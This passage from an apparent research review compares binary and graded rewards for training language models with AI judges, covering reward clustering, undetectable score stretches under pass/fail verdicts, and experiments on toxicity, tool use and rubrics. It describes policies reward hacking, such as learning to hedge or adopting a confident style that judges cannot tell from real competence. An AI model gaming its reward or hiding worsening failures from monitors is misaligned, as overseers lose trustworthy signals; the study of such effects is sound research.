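Here $r$ is the score, $u$ is the true quality, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance below which a gap counts as a tie. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. On the Wimbledon prompt, with a tolerance of three points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%.

Most benchmarks for reward models contain only pairs in which one response is better, so they test only whether a model can identify the better response. A reward model can score almost perfectly on them and still be highly oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good responses.

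Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the extra differences mostly reflect fixed preferences for features of the response, such as its tone, so they do not average out like random error. A policy may learn such features more easily than it learns to give better answers.

### A threshold in the right place

The theory starts with the simplest case, in which every response is either good or bad. The average scores of the two groups are a distance $s$ apart, and each response also gets a bonus or penalty unrelated to quality, spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $+s/2$. The scores of good and bad responses therefore never overlap, and the reward model always ranks a good response above a bad one.

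With the tolerance measured in units of $s$, the two probabilities become

$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$$

A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability:

| Reward | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, tolerance 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Raw score, tolerance 1/3 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 75% |
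| Raw score, tolerance 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Pass/fail, threshold halfway between the groups | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average for raw scores is highest, at 5/6, when the tolerance is 2/3. A threshold halfway between the two groups gets every pair right. GRPO has no tolerance and responds to every gap, so the first row is the closest to ordinary training.

The advantage depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If it is too high by a quarter of the distance $s$, a quarter of the good responses fail and discriminative ability falls to 75%. Specificity falls to 62.5% for pairs of good responses and stays at 100% for pairs of bad ones. If both kinds of pair are equally common, discriminative ability and specificity average about 78%, which is lower than raw scores achieve with the best tolerance.

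Real scores overlap, so the researchers repeated the analysis with normally distributed noise. They proved that a threshold halfway between the groups still gives a higher average than raw scores, whatever the amount of noise and for any tolerance below $s$. But the threshold no longer preserves every distinction. If the groups are two standard deviations apart, pairs of a good and a bad response come out as follows:

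| Reward | Good response ahead | Tie | Bad response ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, tolerance 0 | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Pass/fail | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% |

Merging removes most of the reversals but also many correct distinctions. Specificity rises from zero to 73%. The combined measure is designed to weight missed and false distinctions equally, but a developer whose policy rarely picks up spurious habits might prefer to leave the scores unmerged and keep the 92%.

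### Reward clustering

In practice nobody knows where the good responses end and the bad ones begin. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore developed reward clustering, which finds the levels separately for each group of responses and needs no further training of the reward model. It has four steps:

1. The reward model scores each response, then scores it four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The variation among these scores gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for the response's score $\mu_i$.
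2. For every pair of responses, the algorithm computes the probability that their true scores lie within a chosen distance $\Delta$ of each other.
3. It starts with every response in its own cluster and keeps merging the most similar clusters. It merges two only if every pair in the combined cluster has a probability above a cutoff $p^*$.
4. It ranks the clusters by average score and gives each response its cluster's rank as a reward. The ranks are consecutive whole numbers.

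The probability in the second step treats the scores as normally distributed:

$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For Skywork V1, the researchers set $\Delta$ to 10 points and $p^*$ to 0.8. Suppose dropout gives each Wimbledon score a standard deviation of one point. Two responses can then share a cluster if their scores are less than about 8.8 points apart. The seven answers form two clusters, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper one and the other four in the lower one. Training no longer favors Djokovic over Hsieh. However, Cabal and Farah are now tied with the two wrong answers, because merging cannot move a correct answer into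 the upper cluster if the reward model scored it too low.

The number of levels depends on the scores in each group. A group with widely spread scores may get four levels, while a group with similar scores may get only one, and then the policy learns nothing from it. The whole-number ranks also discard the size of the gaps between clusters, so a large step in quality raises the reward by the same amount as a small one.

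Reward clustering made training runs about 15% longer. The developer has to choose $\Delta$ for each reward model, since every model has its own scale. Viswanathan and colleagues chose it using thirteen handwritten prompts whose responses they had sorted by quality. Changing the number of dropout passes from three to twelve made almost no difference, which suggests that the method's effect depends mostly on $\Delta$ and little on the uncertainty estimate.

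### The benchmark for ties

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that passes the second test gives a policy more incentive to be right than to always give the same right answer.

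Viswanathan and colleagues applied their own two measures to this set, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores for each prompt. They compared raw scores with reward clustering and with a simple median split, which passes the upper half of the responses. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity:

| Reward model | Raw scores | Median split | Reward clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
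| Skywork V1 | 99.2%, 42.4% | 67.6%, 60.4% | 97.4%, 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1%, 45.2% | 67.3%, 60.1% | 96.0%, 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0%, 41.4% | 66.5%, 59.4% | 82.6%, 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3%, 35.4% | 65.7%, 58.7% | 85.4%, 56.0% |

Reward clustering had the best average for all four models, and the median split had the worst, because it passes half the responses no matter how many are correct. If a prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, at least one wrong answer always passes. By this measure, merging scores into two levels at an arbitrary point is worse than not merging them.

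Reward clustering did worse than raw scores with all four models under the benchmark's own scoring. GRM's score, for example, fell from 67.7 to 45.1. The benchmark gives no credit for a prompt's first test if even one correct answer ties with a wrong one, so a method that creates ties is bound to score lower. The two scoring systems differ in how heavily they penalize such ties, and only training a policy can show whether the ties are a serious fault.

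### Training on merged scores

Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs with a known bias toward hedging, the use of words such as "possibly" and "maybe". To build the pairs, they took prompts with precise instructions and sorted a Llama model's responses by whether they followed the instructions and whether they hedged. In 80% of the pairs, both responses had the same tone but only one followed the instructions. In the other 20%, the responses were equally correct and the preferred one hedged. The reward model learned to reward both correctness and hedging.

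Policies trained on its raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as they hedged more and more. In response to a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of, the policy was inserting "possibly" throughout its answer by step 112. With reward clustering, the policy answered "I am a Casino" at both step 64 and step 112. It hedged a little but kept its ability to follow instructions.

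Clipping, which cuts off extreme scores, worked well when hedging made up 10% of the pairs, but at 20% it ruined performance on the instructions. Clipping leaves small differences between mid-range scores unchanged, so it may remove more of the reward for correctness than of the reward for hedging.

This setting suits merging because correctness was the main influence on the preference data, and hedging had a smaller, separate effect. If hedging had changed scores as much as correctness did, the responses could have been clustered by tone.

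A broader test used four existing reward models and 60,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from maths and instruction-following datasets, without their correct answers, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a weak and a strong KL penalty, using three random seeds for each setting, and tested the policies on three benchmarks. That gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in ten of them and caused no significant loss in the other fourteen.

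The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show where the gains came from. The untrained model scored 47.2.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
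| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had damaged the policy, and changed little where raw scores already worked well. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores more than halved the policy's accuracy. Clustering those scores recovered most of the loss, but the policy was still less accurate than before training.

The finding that clustering caused no significant loss also includes a large drop. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run collapsed, and its policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual question. The collapse made the standard deviation so large that the drop was not significant. Runs on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the collapse, but three seeds are too few to tell.

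All these experiments used one base model and one training algorithm, and none used a judge that responds to a prompt. Such judges also have this problem. On the tie prompts in *RewardBench 2*, Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 as a judge and the best version of Skywork V2 scored 81.2. But a judge that prints whole numbers already produces more ties than a reward model, so merging may help it less. Developers also cannot apply dropout to a commercial judge, because that requires access to the network. The nearest substitute would be to sample several grades for each response.

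### Changes that pass/fail verdicts cannot reveal

Cole treats a pass/fail verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and four responses have hidden scores of 3, 4.5, 7 and 8. Later in training, the policy's responses to the same prompts score 1.5, 3.75, 7.5 and 9. Each score is now 1.5 times as far from the pass mark, so the good answers are better and the bad ones are worse, but the verdicts are still two failures and two passes.

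In general, a stretch around the pass mark $\tau$ replaces each score $S$ with

$$S' = \tau + k\,(S - \tau)$$

for some positive $k$. Values of $k$ above 1 push scores away from the pass mark, and values below 1 squeeze them towards it. No score crosses the mark, so no verdict changes, however many responses the judge grades. Adding more pass/fail criteria does not help, because the scores on each new criterion can stretch around its own pass mark.

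A third grade adds a second threshold, which scores can cross when the scale stretches. Suppose hidden scores are normally distributed and a response fails below 4, partly meets the criterion between 4 and 6, and passes above 6. Stretching by a factor of 1.5 changes a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 into 4.5 and 3:

| Hidden scores | Fail | Partly met | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 5, standard deviation 2 | 30.9% | 38.3% | 30.9% |
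| Mean 4.5, standard deviation 3 | 43.4% | 25.8% | 30.9% |

The pass rate is the same in both rows. From it we can tell only that the pass mark is half a standard deviation above the mean, which is true for many combinations of mean and standard deviation. A second threshold gives a second equation, which is enough to determine both values.

Cole proves this for any number of criteria judged together. If the hidden scores are normally distributed and the thresholds stay fixed, three grades per criterion rule out every stretch, so a fourth or fifth rules out nothing more. If one criterion has only two grades, one stretch remains possible, even if all the others have three. If the scores are not normal, additional grades can reveal more changes, but any change that keeps each response within its grade remains undetectable.

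To test the theorem, Cole used a Qwen judge with 27 billion parameters to grade answers from MATH and from SciBench, a set of university science problems. The judge scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria, giving 0.5 about 17% of the time. Cole fitted the normal model to 8,192 early responses per dataset, then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, making fourteen tests across the two datasets.

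Consistent with the theorem, none of the fourteen changes affected the distribution of pass/fail verdicts, but all of them affected the distribution of grades when there were three levels. With 1,024 responses and a 5% false-alarm rate, a statistical test detected each change at least 96.5% of the time. The test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch. A real monitor would have to estimate them, so the test's detection rates are an upper limit on what it could achieve.

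The judge's thresholds also moved during training by more than sampling error could explain. The theorem requires fixed thresholds because a change in the judge's standards can look like a change in the policy. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, Cole's model of ordinary improvement predicted the verdicts less well than assuming no change. The evidence for the method is therefore weakest on open-ended questions, where AI judges are most needed.

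### Changes that no scale reveals

Grading more finely does not expose every harmful change. Cole assumes that the scores on all criteria partly depend on one shared factor, such as the overall competence of the response:

$$S_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the shared factor for response $i$, $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly criterion $j$ depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is variation specific to that criterion. If the policy learns a confident style that raises each score in proportion to $\lambda_j$, the scores look exactly as they would if competence had risen, even if they are continuous. Cole constructed two policies with identical distributions of grades across all seven criteria, although under the model their accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Telling them apart would require outside evidence, such as known correct answers or a judge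 with different weaknesses.

Both hidden changes were artificial. Cole searched real training data for a case in which reward hacking changed the grades exactly as ordinary improvement would, and found none. In ten training runs that rewarded presentation over sound reasoning, the verdicts departed from the expected pattern.

A stretch also earns the policy nothing under a pass/fail reward, because it changes no verdict, so training doesn't directly encourage one. The risk is that the policy's failures can go from incomplete to dangerous without reducing its reward, as long as its pass rate holds.

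Cole's paper, which is about what a developer can detect from verdicts, recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 but does not compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on either 0-to-10 ratings or true/false verdicts, and those trained on ratings had the higher mean score in ten of sixteen comparisons.

### The statistical cost of a cut

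Statisticians have long objected to turning measurements into yes/no outcomes. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study, written with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell, of 21,435 randomised medical trials. About two thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. These enrolled more patients on average than trials with numerical outcomes, yet their results were less precise and less often statistically significant. Some outcomes, such as death, are binary by nature, but in many trials the researchers had converted a numerical measurement into a binary one.

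The loss is easy to calculate for normally distributed scores. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a policy's mean score and knows the standard deviation. If the pass mark is $z$ standard deviations from the mean, the share of the information that pass/fail verdicts keep is

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,\big(1 - \Phi(z)\big)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The share is largest when the pass mark is at the mean, where it equals $2/\pi$, or about 64%. The developer then needs 157 verdicts to match the precision of 100 scores. With a pass mark one standard deviation from the mean, 44% of the information remains. At two standard deviations, when about 98% of responses pass or 98% fail, only 13% remains.

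Additional grades recover the loss quickly if the thresholds are in the best places:

| Grades | Information kept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 11 | 98% |

Adding a third grade recovers almost half of the loss. Liu, Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments on preference labels, where a middle value produced most of the improvement.

These percentages assume that the mean score is the thing worth knowing, and they take no account of bias.

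### Uneven reliability

Parts of a fine scale can mean little, as in one study of medical ratings. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020) examines a scale from 0 to 10 for how well patients with bipolar disorder respond to lithium. Clinicians usually count a score of 7 or more as a response. In the study, 59 raters at 18 sites scored the same 12 case descriptions. For one case with a consensus score of 9, site averages ranged from 7.2 to 9.1. For another with a consensus score of 5, they ranged from 1 to 7.5. The raters evidently agreed about clear successes but disagreed widely about partial ones.

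Nunes and colleagues calculated how much information an observed score gives about the consensus score. When they added enough noise, pass/fail scores were more informative than the full scale. In simulations, pass/fail scores also did better when reliability varied along the scale, but generally did worse when it was constant.

The claim that merging adds information cannot be literally true because, by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no transformation of a score can increase the information it carries. The apparent gain must come from the method of calculation. To represent noise, the researchers added the same number of imaginary ratings to each of the eleven true grades and to each of the two merged classes. The merged classes contained more real ratings, so the added noise diluted them less.

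A merged score can be more useful than the original score even though it contains no more information. Someone who knew how reliable each part of the lithium scale was could give little weight to the difference between a 3 and a 5. GRPO doesn't account for reliability and treats a two-point gap the same way everywhere on the scale. Merging the unreliable grades beforehand accounts for reliability in the reward itself. The same reasoning favours levels of uneven width, wider where a judge is less consistent.

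### When merging helps

Both Viswanathan and colleagues and Cole could accept a scale of a few well-chosen grades, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Reward clustering often leaves three or more levels, and the plain median split did badly in its tests. They make different assumptions about the score differences that merging removes.

Razin and colleagues had found that a larger variance in rewards speeds up learning, but Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance helps only when it comes from differences in quality. In the theory behind reward clustering, score differences within a level are unrelated to quality. This is plausible for questions with a short correct answer, since naming one Wimbledon champion is as good as naming another, but less plausible for an essay or a medical explanation, where almost any two responses differ slightly in quality. If quality varies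 continuously, there may be no gap in the scale for a threshold. In the earlier example with quality spread evenly from 0 to 10, a pass mark rewarded padding and real improvement in the same proportion as the fine scale did.

The effect of merging also depends on the size of the bias. Suppose correct answers are worth 1, wrong ones 0, and the pass mark is 0.6. If hedging adds 0.2 to a score, merging removes the incentive to hedge, because wrong answers still fail. If hedging adds 0.7, every hedged wrong answer passes. A policy that always hedges then gets full reward for every answer and stops learning. The raw scores would also reward hedging, but a hedged answer would earn 1.7 if correct and 0.7 if wrong, so the policy could still learn to be correct.

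Merging therefore protects against small biases but can make large ones worse. No choice of levels will remove a bias that can reverse the verdict, like the effect of the fake judge comments in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

The balance also shifts as the policy improves. Early in training, its responses may differ so much that coarse levels capture most of the important differences. Later, nearly all responses may fall in the top level, and further progress then depends on the small differences that merging removes. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that slower learning could lower the policy's peak performance. A developer could reduce $\Delta$ during training, but that would bring the judge's small preferences back into the reward just when the policy has become skilled at exploiting them.

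### Coarse rewards with fine records

A developer could train the policy on merged levels and still store the original scores for monitoring. Similarly, a commenter on Erik's post points out that a track coach who must either select a runner or not still uses an ordinary stopwatch. Neither Viswanathan and colleagues nor Cole tested merged rewards together with stored fine scores, so the benefits of combining them are inferred from their separate results.

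Storing the fine scores would take little extra work, because reward clustering already computes them before merging. The developer could use them to detect changes in quality that the merged reward misses. For example, if the pass rate held steady while the average score of failing responses fell from 4.5 to 3, the developer would know that the failures were getting worse. The developer could also find that a level had become too wide, if responses within it had different fine scores and a trusted reference judge confirmed that they differed in quality.

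Training also puts less pressure on the stored scores than on the rewards, because the policy gains nothing from raising a score within a level. This protection is only partial, because the same judge produces both. A trick that carries a response over a threshold inflates the stored score as well as the reward, and a style that imitates competence on every criterion cannot be detected from either. If the developer used the stored scores to choose between checkpoints, the selection would favour whatever the judge overrates, though less strongly than training on the scores would.

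With a prompted judge, the developer would have to ask for the fine grade and merge the levels afterwards. A judge asked for a rating from 0 to 10 may not pass the same responses as one asked only whether an answer is acceptable, so recording fine grades could change the reward.

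## Experiments that change only the number of grades

The direct way to test a reward scale is to train the same policy twice, once on coarse grades and once on fine ones. Few researchers have done this, and most of those who have also changed something besides the scale. Among experiments with an AI judge, Zhang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect by comparing true/false and 0-to-10 verdicts on each rubric criterion.

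### True/false verdicts and ratings from 0 to 10

The researchers trained two small Qwen policies using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. Some runs used about 17,000 medical questions from RaR-Medicine, and others used about 16,000 science questions from RaR-Science. Each question had its own rubric. The judge was either the weak Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. The still larger GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on new questions from both datasets and on two outside benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA. The table gives the average score out of 1 and the standard deviation over repeated runs.

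| Policy | Judge | Verdicts | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | true/false | 0.140 ± 0.006 | 0.266 ± 0.004 | 0.371 ± 0.021 | 0.302 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0 to 10 | 0.139 ± 0.007 | 0.255 ± 0.014 | 0.400 ± 0.071 | 0.333 ± 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | true/false | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.383 ± 0.005 | 0.334 ± 0.006 |
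| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0 to 10 | 0.164 ± 0.003 | 0.285 ± 0.006 | 0.402 ± 0.028 | 0.349 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | true/false | 0.260 ± 0.005 | 0.313 ± 0.008 | 0.558 ± 0.006 | 0.516 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0 to 10 | 0.252 ± 0.008 | 0.315 ± 0.004 | 0.555 ± 0.013 | 0.505 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | true/false | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.522 ± 0.007 |
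| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0 to 10 | 0.269 ± 0.003 | 0.326 ± 0.005 | 0.589 ± 0.014 | 0.520 ± 0.011 |

Ratings had the higher average in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the scale made no difference and the comparisons were independent, ratings would still have the higher average in 10 or more about 23% of the time. The gap was larger than both standard deviations in only five comparisons, four favouring ratings and one favouring true/false.

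Whether ratings outperformed true/false verdicts depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.011 on average. This is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, because each trained policy was evaluated on two tests, so the eight comparisons come from only four pairs of training conditions. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings did better in only three of eight. Replacing Qwen2.5-3B with GPT-OSS-20B raised scores by an average of 0.011 under true/false verdicts and 0.019 under ratings, so the stronger judge helped more when it could give partial credit. Across both judges, ratings added an average of 0.014 on the science tests and 0.001 on the medical ones.

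An appendix repeats the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. The policy trained on ratings scored higher on HealthBench (0.318 against 0.314), ResearchQA (0.599 against 0.575) and RaR-Science (0.585 against 0.577), and lower on RaR-Medicine (0.523 against 0.533). These are each policy's highest scores at any checkpoint, reported without standard deviations. They leave out any later decline, so they cannot show which reward better sustains performance in long training.

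### Ties, accuracy and repeatability

For true/false verdicts, the judge is instructed to answer false if a response misses any part of the criterion. Suppose a criterion asks for a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. A response that mentions only blood pressure fails, and so does one that mentions neither risk. On the 0-to-10 scale, the first might get a 5 and the second a 0.

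Ratings therefore produced fewer ties. Under true/false verdicts, between 26% and 38% of the response pairs within a group had equal rewards, and ratings lowered that share in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Groups in which all eight responses tied were already rare under true/false verdicts, at 3% to 8%, because a total over many criteria can take many values. Ratings made these groups rarer still in seven of the eight combinations.

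Something other than fewer ties may have improved the policies. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the judge give true/false verdicts without explanations. For Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions with the stronger judge, this raised the share of fully tied groups from 6% to 39%. The policy's test scores barely changed, at 0.262 and 0.323 without explanations and 0.261 and 0.321 with them.

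More accurate judgments do not explain the improvement either. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each verdict with the consensus of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true/false verdicts in all four of its settings, yet the policies trained on its ratings were usually better. Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate with ratings in three of four settings, but the policies trained on its ratings were usually worse.

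However, accuracy means something different on each scale. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating one point away from the consensus gets 90% of full credit. The consensus is also calculated differently, as a majority vote for verdicts and an average score for ratings.

The measure of repeatability has the same problem. The judge assessed each response five times on each criterion, and ratings agreed with one another better than true/false verdicts did in seven of eight settings. Suppose a judge rates a borderline response 5, 6, 5, 6 and 6. The average gap between two ratings is 0.6 points, so agreement is 94%. If the same judge gave true/false verdicts and drew the line between 5 and 6, the same variation would produce two false verdicts and three true ones, and only 40% of the pairs would agree.

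### Explanation first or verdict first

The prompts for the two kinds of judge differed in output order as well as scale. According to the instructions in the appendix, the true/false judge wrote its explanation before its verdict. The rating template lists the score before the explanation, so the rating judge presumably gave its score first.

When Zhang and colleagues moved the judge's true/false verdict ahead of its explanation, the trained policies did better in 12 of 16 comparisons and tied in two. They did better in all eight comparisons that used the weak judge. The researchers suggest that when a weak judge writes its explanation first, an inaccurate explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

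A fairer comparison therefore sets ratings against true/false verdicts that also come first:

| Judge | Ratings beat true/false with explanation first | Ratings beat true/false with verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

With the order matched, ratings lead in seven of 16 comparisons instead of ten. Of the nine gaps that are now larger than both standard deviations, five favour true/false, all with the weak judge, and four favour ratings, all with the strong judge. A plausible explanation is that a weak judge can tell whether a response meets a criterion but not how close it comes, so its ratings add more error than information.

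With the weak judge, putting the verdict first improved the policies, but not by reducing ties. The share of tied pairs rose in all four combinations of policy and subject.

### One judgment, two rewards

Any experiment that asks the judge for a different kind of answer may change how it judges. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines a binary and a soft reward that avoid this problem, because both can come from the same call to the judge. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the last line of the response, and prints $c = 1$ for correct or $c = 0$ for incorrect. The binary reward is the printed digit. The soft reward uses the probabilities behind it:

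$$r_{\text{soft}} = \begin{cases} \pi(1) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 1 - \pi(0) & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

If the judge assigns all its probability to 0 and 1, $1 - \pi(0)$ equals $\pi(1)$. The soft reward is then its probability that the answer is correct, whichever digit the judge prints.

Because the judge samples its digit, the binary reward equals the soft reward on average but has added sampling noise. Suppose the judge gives one response a 70% chance of being correct and another a 40% chance. The soft reward always puts the first ahead. The binary reward puts it ahead 42% of the time, ties the two 46% of the time and reverses them 12% of the time.

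When every response is correct, the policy under the soft reward learns whatever slightly raises the judge's probability, such as a familiar way of writing the answer. This is the usual drawback of a fine scale under GRPO. With binary rewards, four correct responses with pass probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 all pass together about 90% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing, which is the desired result. In the remaining cases, a correct response fails by chance and gets a large negative advantage, but these failures favour a particular style only if the judge gives that style higher probabilities.

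### Toxicity ratings with five, three and two levels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared three rating scales using human ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany how far they agreed that a response was toxic, on five levels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1.

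| Levels in the training data | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.242 |
| 3 | −0.225 |
| 2 | −0.198 |

Ali and colleagues had participants rate only on a five-point scale. They made the three-level version by merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and the binary version by also discarding every neutral rating. They conclude that five levels are 22% more effective than two, but the binary version had less data as well as fewer levels.

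The training method makes this loss more important. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, and its loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula does not include the size of the difference between two ratings, so the scale can affect training only by determining which pairs exist and which response is preferred. If participants used the five levels equally often and independently, two ratings would differ 80% of the time on five levels and 64% of the time on three. In the binary version, only 32% of the original pairs would contain two non-neutral ratings that differ. Some of the advantage of five levels may therefore come from having more pairs to train on.

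The reported significance tests are puzzling because two gaps of very different sizes have almost the same p-value. The gap between five levels and two is 0.044 (p = 0.0141), while the gap between five levels and three is only 0.017 (p = 0.0140). Both p-values can be right only if the binary estimate is much less precise than the others. The paper's formula implies a standard error of at least 0.0165 for the binary scale and at most 0.007 for each of the other two. The difference between three levels and two would then have a p-value between 0.10 and 0.16. The researchers call this difference marginal and report no p-value for it. Alternatively, one of the two printed p-values may be a mistake.

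Keeping every rater's verdict mattered more than keeping every grade. Each response had about three raters on average. When Ali and colleagues kept all five levels but used only one rater's verdict per response, toxicity fell by 0.146, less than it did with binary labels from all the raters. Using one rater also reduced the amount of training data, so the difference could be due to fewer opinions per response, fewer training examples, or both.

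An advantage of this study over the experiments with rubrics is that people provided the training labels and a model provided the test scores, so a policy could not raise its score just by learning quirks that a training judge shared with the grader. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. On a test of general knowledge, the scale had no consistent effect. Five levels did better than two for three of the models and worse for the other four.

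### Partial credit from fixed rules

Two further experiments replace the judge with a fixed rule, which removes the judge's errors and leaves only the effect of the scale on learning. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained small models with GRPO to call software tools. A correct call needs the right tool, the right parameter names and the right values, and the rule compared each of these with a known solution. The researchers tried four versions of the rule, from the finest to the coarsest, and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use:

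| Reward for a set of tool calls | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for overlapping names, credit for each value | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Names must match exactly, credit for each value | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| Names and values of a call's parameters must all match | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
| Everything must match | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

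The first step down the table changes how finely the rule grades each part, and the three models lost 5.5, 0.9 and 4.3 percentage points. The remaining steps combine separate verdicts into fewer, stricter ones, and the models lost another 4.0, 0.7 and 3.9 points. Both kinds of granularity seem to have helped by similar amounts.

Partial credit helped Qwen2.5-3B least. It was the strongest policy before training, scoring 33% on the benchmark, while the other two scored 19% and 22%. A stronger policy more often produces a group with at least one perfect set of calls, so it can learn from an all-or-nothing reward, whereas the weaker policies needed credit for partly correct sets.

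With the all-or-nothing reward, the models also got worse at different tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B remained about as good at writing simple calls, but its ability to recognise when no available tool was relevant fell from 56% to 12%. Llama-3.2-3B kept that ability but got worse at writing simple calls.

Qian and colleagues describe finer rewards as more stable, citing training curves in which coarser rewards rise less. But an all-or-nothing rule scores the same policy lower than a partial-credit rule does, so a lower curve does not mean that training was less stable. They do not report how much results varied across repeated runs for this comparison.

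An all-or-nothing reward and a fractional one can also favour different policies. Suppose a task has four requirements. One policy always meets three of them, while another meets all four 60% of the time and only one the rest of the time. The fractional reward averages 0.75 for the first policy and 0.70 for the second, so it favours the policy that never completes the task. The all-or-nothing reward averages 0 and 0.60, so it favours the second. Partial credit apparently led policies towards complete answers in *ToolRL*, but this effect depends on an almost correct answer being a step towards a correct one.

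Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, found tasks of both kinds. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using search and calculation. One reward was 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 otherwise. The other was token-level F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the known answer. If the known answer is "Sir Isaac Newton" and the model writes "Isaac Newton", the exact-match reward is 0 and the F1 reward is 0.8.

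The researchers scored both policies by exact match on five benchmarks. The average was 48.0 with the binary reward and 48.2 with the graded one. The graded reward raised the score on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, from 40.4 to 41.6, and on the harder MuSiQue from 21.1 to 22.9. It lowered the scores on GSM8K and FinQA, where the answers are numbers and a wrong answer such as "1,350 dollars" can share half its words with the correct one, "1,250 dollars".

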